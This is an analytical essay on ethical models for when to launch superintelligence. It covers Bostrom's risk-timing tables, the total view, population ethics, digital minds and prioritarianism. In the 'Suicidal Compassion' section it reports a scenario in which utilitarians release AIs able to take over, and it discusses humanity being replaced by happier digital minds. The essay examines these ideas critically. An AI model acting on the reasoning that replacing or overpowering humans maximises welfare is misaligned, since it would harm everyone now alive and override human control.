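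In the table, safety is assumed to improve by 10% a year, and each row includes the changes from the rows above. The delays are Bostrom's, and the percentages follow from his formulas.

| Version of the model | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Delay starting from 20% | Delay starting from 50% | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
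| 3% discount rate | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life twice as good after success | 72% | None | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Curvature of 0.26 | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

The 97% figure is much more sensitive to the assumptions than the delays are. A modest discount rate cuts it by more than half. In every version, a developer who starts with a 50% probability of catastrophe should wait about 7 to 11 years, then launch even though the probability is still at least 15%.

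A better life after success can justify launching sooner, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate and 10% yearly progress on safety, a developer facing more than about 34% risk should wait however good life after success would be, because waiting raises the chance of success. If success would only make life longer, discounting the future favors a later launch because people value the added years less, but it can favor an earlier one when life would also be much better, since impatient people want the improvement sooner.

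With curvature, the utility of x years, adjusted for discounting and quality, is x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ). If γ (gamma) is 0, every adjusted year is equally valuable. Bostrom takes 0.26 from health economists' estimates of how people value longer lives. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Someone with a gamma of 0.26 would also refuse it, but would accept if the chance of doubling were above 60%. Few people would accept a nearly 40% chance of immediate death on those terms, so 0.26 may be too low for gambles this large. Bostrom also tries a function under which people become relatively more cautious as the stakes grow. It gives similar delays in most cases but much longer ones when the gain is very large. In a 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, the best length of time to run a risky AI also depends heavily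 on curvature.

### Pausing once the system exists

In the model so far, the developer could launch today and safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom thinks that researchers will learn much more once they can study the actual system, and that progress will then slow as they run out of easy problems. In his more detailed model, the catastrophe probability falls at a yearly rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, then at 25% for a year, at 5% or 10% for five more years, and at 2% after that.

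If a system is five years away and the probability of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the probability is about 39% when the system is built. On Bostrom's assumptions, the best pause before launch is then 1.3 years, which reduces the probability to about 20%. A developer that could build the system immediately would do better still to build it and then pause for the same 1.3 years, an approach he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It would launch 3.7 years earlier than if it had taken five years to build the system and launched without a pause, and the risk would be about 26%.

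The length of the pause depends almost entirely on the assumed schedule of progress. Most of the pauses in Bostrom's results last 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years, ending when one of the schedule's phases ends and progress slows. Bostrom gives reasons for expecting fast progress at first, but he doesn't estimate the rates from data. If researchers learned little from studying the finished system, a late pause would lose most of its advantage.

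A change in the ordinary death rate would also change the length of the pause. If deaths before the launch became as rare as he expects after a success, the 1.3-year pause would grow to 6.3 years. If new weapons or wars doubled the death rate, many pauses would shrink. He thinks a sudden change around that time is more likely to raise the death rate than lower it, since new medicines need trials and take years to reach most of the world.

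Bostrom also considers safety tests for a developer who doesn't know the initial catastrophe probability and gives equal weight to seven values between 1% and 99%, which average 50%. Each time safety work has reduced the risk by another 20%, the developer runs a test that the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. If the system is available immediately, the average risk is 40% by the first test. A pass lowers the developer's estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%.

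With tests, the developer decides when to launch based on the results instead of choosing a date in advance. In one scenario, this lengthens the average wait from 1.5 years to 3 and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected utility improves in all eight scenarios, by 0.06% to 3.6%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to how crude his tests are. He adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers are willing to act on the results, which seems the harder condition to meet for a company under pressure to launch.

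### From the model to a policy

Bostrom says the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". Nobody fully controls when superintelligence arrives, and trying to delay it could cause other harms. Development might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computing power might accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards, or a temporary ban might become permanent.

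He is less worried about a leading developer that pauses for extra precautions while it is ahead of its competitors. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that any developer's lead is only a few months, so the developer in the earlier example could not pause for 1.3 years without losing its lead unless its competitors paused too.

Haggstrom, who counts Bostrom among the thinkers who have most influenced him on AI, worries in *Full speed ahead!* that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper as a reason to rush. He calls its focus on existing people "a kind of deniability clause", because Bostrom could say that he had only worked out the consequences of one ethical view. Haggstrom argues that researchers are still responsible for what they choose to publish first. A reader made a similar complaint on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning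 and AI risk where Bostrom posted the paper. Bostrom accepted that people might quote it this way, said the same was true of much of his work, and admitted that staying on message wasn't his strength. The paper is easy to read this way, since its abstract says the models suggest that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting".

### The assumed medical gains

Some LessWrong readers questioned the 1,400-year figure. One called it arbitrary and said Bostrom could just as well have chosen a million. In the timing model, a million would only shorten the best delay from 9.4 years to 9.1 when the starting risk is 50%. But if success raised average remaining life only to 60 years, the best delay would be about 11 years at a starting risk of 20% and almost 20 years at 50%. The case for launching soon therefore requires success to extend lives by centuries, but the exact number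 of centuries matters little.

Another reader objected that Bostrom never estimates how likely major life extension is without superintelligence. Bostrom says such life extension could change the answer considerably. If we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence, because most people alive today could expect to live that long. Other readers suggested cryonics, which preserves people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them.

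Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics or longevity research would justify a longer wait. But very few people sign up for cryonics, longevity research has been slow, and treatments might be too expensive for most of the world. He also thought that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, another reason to pause as late as possible. He gave no probability of a breakthrough. His main results still assume 40 remaining years of life, so they are too favourable to an early launch if a breakthrough is at all likely.

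### What life-years leave out

People care about more than how long and how well they live. One LessWrong reader listed wanting their children to have happy lives, wanting the world not to end, and wanting to live in a world they understand. He thought the surgery analogy hid this because it has a utilitarian planner make a decision that belongs to the patient. Haggstrom guesses, without survey evidence, that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He argues that overriding such preferences on the grounds that people are confused about their own interests would be paternalism, and he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent first.

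Bostrom agreed that people have these preferences. He had argued in the paper that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because old people may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake and young people an earlier one for their grandparents'. He thought AI could help people understand the world, much of which is already a mystery to them. He placed the wish for humanity to continue in the analysis of future generations, which he had put off. As for the patient, he said that calculating the consequences of a decision doesn't settle who should make it.

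Other readers thought a calculation without future generations wasn't worth doing. One imagined that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived out a happy life. On a person-affecting view that counts only welfare, nothing terrible would have happened, yet almost any politician would call it a catastrophe. The reader also pointed out that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste over centuries. Bostrom answered that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it might be one part of a more plausible ethics. He also argued that government spending looks more like an effort to benefit current citizens than one to benefit all possible future people equally.

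Even a small concern for future people can delay the launch a lot. One reader proposed a case in which people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make the future safer. In the timing model, with an initial risk of 50% and 10% yearly progress, this moves the launch from 9.4 years away to almost 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to about 6%. Launching earlier gains existing people relatively little, so even a slight interest in humanity's survival gives them good reason to wait.

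### Killing 97% to extend the lives of 3%

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A LessWrong reader used this to compare a launch that has a 97% chance of killing everyone with an alternative that kills 97% of people for certain and gives the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. In the simplest model, both options give 42 expected years per person, compared with 40 for doing nothing, so both are better than doing nothing on this measure. The reader expected almost everyone to find the certain killing monstrous. He added that anyone with even a slight concern for future generations should think the launch worse, because the 3% who survived the killing could have descendants.

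Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only that a launch at a risk below 97% increases life expectancy under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model ignores curvature and how the gains are distributed, so he went on to build more complicated ones. He also suggested that deliberately killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the two score the same. Killing most people would also leave the survivors far better off than the victims, and some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance.

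The reader answered that the later models have the same problem at a lower percentage. If the initial risk is 50% and safety improves by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the timing model is when the risk is still 32%. He is right that adding curvature doesn't solve this. If a lottery chose the victims, each person would face the same prospects as in the gamble, so any rule that adds up people's expected utilities would score the lottery and the gamble equally, whatever the curvature. Bostrom's other two reasons, which concern how people die and inequality between them, do distinguish the two options. But neither reason is part of his models, and a sum of expected life-years doesn't measure either one.

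## Counting future generations and digital minds

The total view counts everyone who will ever live, including people whose existence depends on the choice. One outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare, and a good year of life adds the same amount whether the person is alive today or born in a thousand years. On this view, the loss from extinction includes all the lives that would have followed, as well as the deaths of everyone now alive.

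To add those lives to the two-group example, let F be the value of all future lives if humanity survives, in life-years per person now alive. Without a launch, living people have 35 years each on average and the future adds F. With a launch, they can expect 38.5 years, but the future adds only 0.7F, because a failure would leave no future. The launch therefore gains 3.5 years and loses 0.3F, so the loss exceeds the gain whenever F is more than 3.5/0.3, or about 11.7.

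For eight billion people, 11.7 years each is about 93 billion life-years. Roughly 130 million babies are born every year, and at today's life expectancy of 73 they will live a total of about 9.5 billion years. Counting the next ten years of births is therefore enough to turn the verdict against launching. Someone who weighted future people at only 1% of living people would reach the same verdict if births continued at this rate for about a thousand years.

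### Astronomical waste

Bostrom used much larger numbers in his 2003 article on astronomical waste. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, so each year of delay in settling it would mean that an enormous number of people never live.

Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should care far more about safety than speed, because a delay loses only a small part of the future while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a delay of ten million years would lose no more than about 1% of that future. By his estimate, cutting the probability of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

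A developer that accepted this argument would keep working on safety long past the point that is best for people now alive. The main reason to stop would be the risk that humanity dies out from another cause first, which is why the developer in Binder's survival model eventually launches.

The argument supports waiting, which is different from never launching. In the two-group example, the only options are to launch now or never, and the calculation above assumed that the future would be worth F either way. But a successful superintelligence might protect humanity from other disasters or make it possible to settle other stars. If F is large, launching at 30% risk is better than never launching as long as success makes the future more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times as valuable. If success made it ten times as valuable, launching would be better under the total view at any catastrophe probability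 below about 90%. The total view can therefore justify far more risk than a sum over living people when the choice is now or never, but far less when the developer can wait.

### How much future there is to lose

*High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), by the philosopher David Thorstad, challenges the very large estimates. In his simplest model, each century of human life is worth v, and humanity has the same probability r of dying out in every century. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only as much as four centuries of human life, regardless of how many stars humanity could settle.

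The model also limits the value of reducing risk. Surviving this century is worth v/r on average, counting this century and any that follow. Removing this century's risk entirely raises the chance of surviving it by r, so it adds r × v/r = v, or one century's worth of value, whatever r is. The size of the risk cancels out because a higher risk makes protection more urgent but also means that the people protected will probably have fewer descendants.

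People who defend larger estimates usually reply that we live in an unusually dangerous period, after which the risk will fall to almost nothing. Thorstad doubts that the evidence for this is strong enough. In a later article, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, he added that the estimates often assume humanity will grow to fill the available space, although people may choose to have few children.

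His objection undermines the case for waiting ten million years, but it doesn't justify the launch in the two-group example. At the current birth rate, a century of new lives is worth about 119 life-years per living person. Four centuries are worth about 475, so a 30% chance of losing them is an expected loss of about 140, against a gain of 3.5. F would fall below 11.7 only if the risk from other causes were at least around 90% per century. A more promising defence of the launch is that success would make humanity safer. If it cut the risk from 20% to 10% per century, the expected future would grow from four centuries to nine. A 70% chance of nine centuries is better than a certain four, but still worse than waiting for a safer launch, if that is possible.

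All these figures assume that future lives will be good. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* (jonleighton and david-veldran, 2026) argues that even an AI that faithfully follows present human values could lock in practices that cause large-scale suffering. If suffering outweighed happiness, F would be negative and the total view would count humanity's survival as a loss. Anyone who uses the total view to argue against a risky launch therefore needs a reason to expect a good future.

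### People who might never exist

The usual argument for counting such people begins with decisions that affect who is born. Suppose a society runs down its infrastructure to pay for a short boom. As a result, different couples meet and have different children. A century later, people live worse lives than others would have lived under a better policy. But the people who are alive would not have existed under that policy, so the boom has made none of them worse off. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a strict person-affecting view gives us no moral reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations, and think most people would reject the view for this reason.

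The philosopher Jan Narveson takes the other side with his slogan that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". Someone who is never created doesn't miss anything, and nobody can complain on her behalf. The philosopher Simon Knutsson adds that new beings may suffer or harm others and can't consent to being created. Some philosophers hold an asymmetric view, on which we have strong reasons not to create miserable lives but none to create happy ones. A judge can also count everyone and give extra weight to people who already exist.

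The total view has a well-known problem of its own. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of one trillion. Two trillion people with a welfare of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of two trillion, so the total view ranks their world higher. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) describes an even less attractive version. The total view still ranks the larger population above the smaller, happy one when we add any number of people in agony to the larger population, as long as we also add enough barely good lives.

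Arrhenius then proves that the trouble isn't limited to the total view. He sets out five conditions that most people would expect any ranking of populations to meet:

- If two populations are the same size, everyone in the first is equally well off, and each of them is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
- Giving one person a slight benefit is not better than giving excellent lives, instead of barely good ones, to a large enough number of others.
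- A slight loss to one of the best-off people can be worth accepting if it raises enough worse-off people to almost the same level.
- Some number of terrible lives is bad enough that adding them is no better than adding any number of people with good lives.
- Some number of excellent lives is at least as good an addition as some number of terrible lives accompanied by any number of barely good ones.

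No ranking meets all five; the total view, for example, breaks the last one. Arrhenius assumes only that the ranking is transitive, so the result holds even if the ranking leaves some pairs of populations unranked. A global utility function that compares futures with different populations will therefore have at least one consequence that most people find hard to accept.

Some philosophers found a gap in the proof, which assumes that a finite series of slight losses can turn an excellent life into a terrible one. Without that assumption, a theory can meet the conditions by treating some kinds of welfare as more important than any amount of a lesser kind. Thornley (2021), in *The impossibility of a satisfactory population prospect axiology*, replies that real actions always have uncertain results, so we need to rank gambles. He proves similar theorems for gambles without the disputed assumption,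 and these are the relevant ones for a launch.

Another response is to accept the repugnant conclusion. In an online discussion of Thornley's paper, the economist Dean Spears suggested that a satisfactory theory is possible if we stop requiring it to avoid that conclusion, and Thornley agreed that a theory could imply it and still be satisfactory. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020) argue in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* that theories that disagree about imaginary populations may still agree about the options a government actually has. For AI, whether they agree depends on the decision. If safety work is quickly reducing a 50% risk, waiting is better on both the total view and Bostrom's calculation for existing people. At a risk of around 19%, launching is better in Bostrom's main example, but waiting is still better on the total view.

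### Digital minds

Future welfare may include the welfare of digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious and that its interests could matter morally. They use the term super-beneficiary for a being superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection to utilitarianism. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarianism would require everyone else to give it everything.

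Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could outdo humans, several of which need no exotic kind of happiness:

- **Cost:** if the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 times as much life.
- **Speed:** on fast hardware, a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.
- **Copying:** software can multiply as fast as people can build computers to run it.
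- **Pleasure:** evolution gave humans boredom and intense pain because they helped our ancestors reproduce, and a designer could leave both out.

A reader objected, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, that this list mixes two claims. One is that a single mind could get more from each resource than any human can, and the other is that a large number of ordinary minds could together outweigh humanity. The difference matters to someone who doubts that many small benefits can add up to a large one, but a simple sum does not reflect it.

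Shulman and Bostrom write that if super-beneficiaries already existed, a simple utilitarian calculation would imply that we should give them all our resources and let humanity die out once we were no longer useful. More familiar principles could also harm humans. For example, if a government paid every person an equal basic income and digital minds qualified, their numbers could drive the payment below what a human needs to survive.

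Shulman and Bostrom warn that focusing only on the welfare of humans, or only on that of digital minds, could be disastrous for the other group. They propose a compromise in which digital minds get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. By the total view, this is about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. For humans, it might be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because an economy run by digital minds could be many orders of magnitude richer than today's. They say the harder problem is making the arrangement last once humans are a tiny minority.

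Digital minds could also change the value of a failed launch. In the two-group example, failure is worth zero because everyone dies. But if the AI that killed everyone went on to create flourishing minds worth as much as the human future, the only loss from failure would be the remaining years of people now alive. The future would then be worth F in every case, and the launch would again be better by 3.5 years.

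### "Suicidal Compassion"

*Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, warns that total utilitarian reasoning inside AI companies endangers humanity. Total utilitarianism seeks the largest sum of welfare, counted equally across species. If AIs can be conscious and much happier than humans for the same resources, that sum may come from a world without humans. Only a few utilitarians would need to want that outcome for it to be dangerous. The commentary describes a scenario in which the public votes to keep humans in control of society, and utilitarians who see this as a huge loss of future welfare release AIs capable of taking over.

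The first part of this argument agrees with Shulman and Bostrom about a simple sum. The second part is a prediction about how people would act. AI Frontiers acknowledges the 99.99% compromise but expects that utilitarians who had to choose between humans and AIs would almost certainly choose AIs.

AI Frontiers also claims that a large fraction of the people developing AI are utilitarians or lean strongly that way, but it cites no survey. Its only figures are estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley, who thinks about 10% of people in the field would accept the end of humanity because they believe AIs will be more moral than we are, and about 5% because they believe AIs will be better at surviving. AI Frontiers doesn't explain how he made these estimates. It treats the 10% as utilitarians, but someone can believe that AIs will be more moral than us without wanting to maximise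 total welfare. The estimates also cover AI professionals in general, so they don't support AI Frontiers' suggestion that utilitarian thinking is more common among company leaders.

The other evidence in AI Frontiers is indirect. The computer scientist Rich Sutton said that human extinction would be acceptable if humans were holding the universe back, but AI Frontiers classes him as an accelerationist, someone who values intelligence and complexity more than welfare. Two of the writers it quotes on giving control to AIs have worked at Forethought, a research organisation, and one of them was comparing AI rule with rule by a single human, not with democracy. AI Frontiers also names company staff with roots in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Belonging to it doesn't make someone a total utilitarian, and AI Frontiers concedes that perhaps none of the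 people it names would endorse human extinction.

Utilitarians can reply that their theory is usually a reason for caution. A developer that counts future generations should accept much less risk than one that counts only living people, provided it can wait. A utilitarian who accepted the compromise would also give up only 0.01% of the resources to avoid a conflict with the rest of humanity. Shulman and Bostrom add that anyone unsure which moral theory is right has reason to reserve something for existing humans.

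How well the first reply works depends on what a utilitarian expects an uncontrolled AI to leave behind. Suppose a failed launch has an even chance of producing minds worth as much as the human future and otherwise produces nothing of value. Launching is then worse than not launching if F is above about 23, which is still only twenty years of births. But if those minds would be worth ten times the human future, a one-in-ten chance of producing them would cancel the loss. The result therefore depends on guesses about whether an AI that killed everyone would be happy, or conscious at all. A utilitarian who wants happy digital minds would do better to wait until humans can create them safely, unless she expects that humans will never allow it, as the person in AI Frontiers' scenario does.

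### Weighting welfare by connectedness

As an alternative to utilitarianism, AI Frontiers recommends the theory that Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, would have each agent maximise

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ,

where wᵢ is the welfare of individual i and cᵢ is that individual's connectedness to the agent. Utilitarianism sets every c to 1, while egoism sets the agent's own c to 1 and all the others to 0. Hendrycks wants something in between, so that a parent cares most about her own child and less, but still something, about strangers.

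He measures connectedness by shared information. An agent's identity consists of pieces such as memories, values and skills. Everyone who carries a piece gets an equal share of the credit for it, so a memory that two friends share connects them more than a language that millions speak. For public decisions, he treats the whole community as the agent. Connectedness fades over time, so children and grandchildren count for much more than people a million years from now.

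Dividing the credit avoids the repugnant conclusion. Suppose a community's members each have a welfare of 100, and a tenth of the community's identity is generic information that any newcomer would share. The weights add up to 1, so the community's score is 100. If a vast number of newcomers with a welfare of 1 arrive, they take over almost all the credit for the generic tenth. The score then falls to about 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 = 90.1, and adding more newcomers can't raise it.

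The same formula gives a different answer for super-beneficiaries. If the newcomers have a welfare of 10,000, the score rises to about 1,090. If they replace the original members completely, it is still 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000, ten times what it was before. Hendrycks rejects a similar trade, in which a city sells its parks to power an ecstatic AI, because the AI has no connection to the city. But AIs that learn from human writing share at least our languages and general knowledge. He suggests that stable values would filter out such generic overlap, and he doesn't claim to have found the final measure. Unless the overlap is close to zero, though, the formula allows replacement by sufficiently happy minds, even though it rules out replacement by huge numbers of barely happy ones. Shulman and Bostrom anticipated a related difficulty, that people may have closer ties to the AIs they work with than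 to humans on the other side of the world.

In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a blogger who defends impartial ethics also objects that creating a million exact copies of a person being tortured would add almost nothing bad under Hendrycks's measure, because it divides credit among the copies. In a world where everyone is miserable, adding people who are slightly less miserable would raise the score. Hendrycks's illustrative weights also make a person count about 360 billion times as much to herself as a foreign stranger does, and the blogger doubts that enjoying one meal matters more than feeding everyone in India.

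A judge who used connectedness to assess a developer would also have to decide whose connections count. Using the developer's connections would give its staff and their families far more weight than most of the people it puts at risk. Using humanity's connections would avoid that, but people who have rare memories, languages or skills would still get more weight than people who resemble millions of others, even if their welfare were the same. That would violate the impartiality principle that gave everyone an equal weight in Harsanyi's sum.

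## Giving extra weight to the worse off

Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Unlike connectedness, which weights people by who they are, it treats everyone at the same level of welfare alike, so it respects the impartiality principle. The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the view in an influential 1991 lecture.

*Ex post approaches to prioritarianism and sufficientarianism* (Adler, Bossert and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formula, which adds up g(w) for every person, where w is the person's welfare and g is a function that rises with welfare, but more slowly at higher levels. If g is the square root, raising someone from 1 to 4 adds one point to the total, and so does raising someone from 4 to 9, although the worse-off person gains only three units of welfare and the better-off person gains five.

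Any such formula satisfies the Pigou–Dalton principle, under which moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the total stays the same and the two don't change places. If three people have welfare of 1, 2 and 5, moving one unit from the third to the second leaves the sum at 8 and the minimum at 1, so a utilitarian and a judge who looks only at the worst-off person would both be indifferent. But the sum of the square roots rises from 4.65 to 4.73.

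Prioritarians also differ from that second judge in letting the worst-off person lose if others gain enough. The philosopher Roger Crisp objected that this could justify a large loss to someone badly off if enough better-off people each gained a little. Egalitarians care about the gaps between people, so their ranking of two outcomes, unlike a prioritarian's, can depend on how well off an unaffected person is.

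### Diamond's lottery

The coin toss between Ann and Bob comes from Diamond's comment on Harsanyi's theorem, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). An impartial judge is indifferent between giving the benefit to Ann and giving it to Bob. The independence axiom then requires her to be indifferent between giving it to Bob outright and tossing a coin for it, because the toss only replaces half of Bob's chance of benefiting with an equally good chance for Ann. Diamond rejected this conclusion. He accepted the axiom for individuals but not for society, because how society reaches a decision can also matter.

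Harsanyi replied in 1975 that someone who decides on behalf of others should meet, if anything, higher standards of rationality than in her own affairs. John Broome defended the axioms differently, and Fleurbaey (2009) adopts his defence in *Assessing risky social situations*. If a fair chance matters, then losing a fair toss is a better outcome for Ann than never having had a chance, and her utility should reflect the difference. This preserves the axioms, but the judge now has to decide how much a fair chance is worth.

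A launch already gives everyone the same 30% chance of dying, so a lottery wouldn't make it fairer. But Diamond's example shows that anyone who gives priority to the worse off has to decide whether "worse off" refers to people's prospects or to what they end up with.

### Priority for prospects or for outcomes

In the two-group example, suppose we give priority to the worse off by taking the square root of each person's remaining years, then add the results for one person from each group. Without a launch, the score is √10 + √60, or about 10.9. Ex ante, we take the square root of each person's expected years, so the launch scores √21 + √56, or about 12.1. Ex post, we take the square roots of the years each person would get in each outcome, then average over success and failure, so the launch scores 0.7 × (√30 + √80), or about 10.1. Launching is therefore better than not launching ex ante,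 but worse ex post.

Compared with a plain sum of expected years, giving priority to the worse off raises the highest acceptable probability of catastrophe if people are judged by their prospects before a launch (ex ante), because the old are then the worse-off group and a launch more than doubles their expected years. It lowers that probability if people are judged by how their lives turn out (ex post), because the worst-off people are then those who die in a failed launch, and that could be everybody.

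The ex post formula is the same one that described cautious people in Sen's objection to Harsanyi, but the square root now represents the judge's concern for the worse off, and people themselves may care only about expected years. Both interpretations give the same score, so we can't tell from it whether a judge who rejects the launch is respecting people's caution or adding her own concern for the worse off. She could also do both, by taking the square root once for their caution and again for her concern. The table gives the highest acceptable catastrophe probability in each case.

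| Rule | People care only about expected years | People rank gambles by the square root of years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum | 36% | 24% |
| Priority for prospects (ex ante) | 43% | 27% |
| Priority for outcomes (ex post) | 24% | 14% |

A judge who cared only about the worse-off group's expected years would accept a risk of up to two thirds, but Rawls's rule forbids the launch however small the risk.

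### The case for looking at outcomes

Adler and Sanchirico (2006) argue for the ex post version in *Inequality and Uncertainty*. They imagine two equally well-off people and two policies. The uncertain policy gives 900 units of welfare to one person, with an even chance for each, and the certain policy gives 400 to both. Ex ante, the uncertain policy is better, because each person can expect 450 units and their prospects are equal. Ex post, it is sure to create a large inequality, so a judge may prefer the certain policy. If both people start from zero and the judge adds up the square roots of their welfare, the certain policy scores 40 and the uncertain one 30.

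Their main argument relies on a different form of the sure-thing principle from the one Harsanyi used. If two policies would do equally well in some state of the world, such as rain, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what happens when it rains. The ex post version satisfies this principle because it scores each state separately, but the ex ante version violates it. Suppose a policy would move welfare from Janet to John if it rains. Whether this makes their prospects more equal depends on which of them does better when it's sunny, even though the policy changes nothing in that case.

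The ex ante version still uses the sure-thing principle to calculate each individual's expected welfare. Adler and Sanchirico say that defenders of this version have to explain why the principle applies to individuals but not to society. They also argue that violating the principle makes a planner inconsistent over time. For example, a planner who tosses a coin to give Ann and Bob equal chances seems to have the same reason to toss again once Ann has won. Fleurbaey mentions a reply from the economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who would let the planner remember that Bob has already had his chance.

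Adler and colleagues prove that the ex post formula follows from a short list of conditions, including Pigou–Dalton for choices without risk, expected utility for society, and a requirement to ignore anyone who faces the same risk under both options. According to Voorhoeve's book review *Matthew D. Adler* (2013), Adler thinks governments should use this type of formula for large-scale policies.

The main drawback of the ex post version is that it can recommend a policy that is worse for everybody in expectation. Janet and John would both choose the uncertain policy if they cared only about their own expected welfare. Adler and Sanchirico prove that every ex post rule that favours equality has this problem in some cases, and they accept it. Fleurbaey's reason for accepting it is that Janet and John agree only because neither knows who will win. Anyone who knew how the coin would land would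 see that the uncertain policy was bad for one of them.

### The case for looking at prospects

That reason doesn't apply to a launch in which everyone shares the same fate. Suppose all eight billion people have 35 years left and a successful launch would give each of them 55. At a 30% risk, a launch raises everyone's expected years to 38.5, and nobody ends up better off than anybody else. If people care only about expected years, they all want the launch. Under the ex post formula, launching still scores lower than not launching, because 0.7 × √55 is about 5.2 and √35 is about 5.9. Fleurbaey objects that this makes society more cautious than its members, and asks how a concern about inequality could justify such paternalism when there is no inequality.

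The online essay *Ex ante prioritarianism and negative-leaning utilitarianism do not override individual interests* defends the ex ante version by distinguishing trade-offs within one life from trade-offs between lives. A person may risk great suffering for her own great happiness, but nobody may impose that suffering on her to make somebody else happy. On this view, an old person who would stake 10 years of life on a 70% chance of 30 is making a trade within her own life, and a judge who wants to help her shouldn't second-guess it.

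But the ex ante version can approve changes that are certain to do harm. Fleurbaey imagines climate change that will ruin either the tropics or the high latitudes and benefit the other, making the final distribution of welfare much worse either way. If nobody knows which region will suffer, everyone's expected welfare may be unchanged, in which case the ex ante version treats the change as harmless. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Ex-ante prioritarianism violates sequential ex-ante pareto* that the ex ante version can also recommend a series of choices that leaves everybody with worse prospects. Critics find much the same fault in the ex post version.

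Fleurbaey proposes a compromise. For each possible outcome, the judge finds the level of welfare that would be equally good if everyone had it, then takes the expected value of those levels. With square roots, 10 years for the old and 60 for the young is as good as about 29.7 years for everyone. A successful launch is as good as 52.0 years for everyone, and failure is worth 0. With a 0.7 chance of success, the launch is worth 0.7 × 52.0, or about 36.4. This is more than 29.7, so the launch is better under Fleurbaey's rule. The highest acceptable risk is 43%, the same as in the ex ante version. With square roots, the two methods always give the same limit when failure leaves everyone with nothing.

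Fleurbaey's rule also distinguishes between a shared gamble and a lottery that selects victims, while both versions of prioritarianism score them equally. In the population where everyone has 35 years, a launch with a 30% chance of killing everyone is worth 38.5 years each, so the rule accepts it. If a successful launch instead required killing a random 30% of people, it would be worth only about 27 years each, and the rule would reject it. This captures part of the LessWrong reader's objection to Bostrom.

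The compromise can count a choice as worse even when it is worse for no one. Suppose Ann can either keep 2 units of welfare or take an even chance of 4 or 0, while Bob has 2 units whatever she does. Ann is indifferent and the choice doesn't affect Bob, but with square roots the rule counts the gamble as worse. Bob's level of welfare also influences the score, even though Ann's choice can't change it. The dead are the clearest real example of people whose welfare is fixed, so a judge might have to know how well past generations lived before deciding about a launch. Fleurbaey shows that avoiding this problem while keeping some basic conditions of rationality requires going back to a weighted sum of expected utilities.

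Some people think a risk that everyone shares is especially bad because it could end in a universal catastrophe. Fleurbaey suspects that their real worry is about the next generations, whom the calculation should already include. But his own model can't include them in a launch decision, because it assumes a fixed population and a failed launch would prevent those generations from existing.

### Bostrom on the old, the sick and the poor

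Bostrom claims that giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off favours an earlier launch than his main models suggest. People who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. The old and the sick are also less able to wait for the odds to improve.

Bostrom considers the objection that populations in poor countries are younger, so the poor might have more years left than the rich and therefore more reason to wait. He replies that life expectancy at birth is more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap in average remaining years is smaller, but people in poor countries still have fewer.

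Bostrom argues qualitatively that prioritarian weighting shortens timelines, and he gives priority to people according to their situation before the launch. This is close to the ex ante version, which raises the acceptable risk in the two-group example. A judge who instead gave priority according to outcomes would accept less risk than with a plain sum, and so would presumably want a later launch. Bostrom does not discuss this difference.

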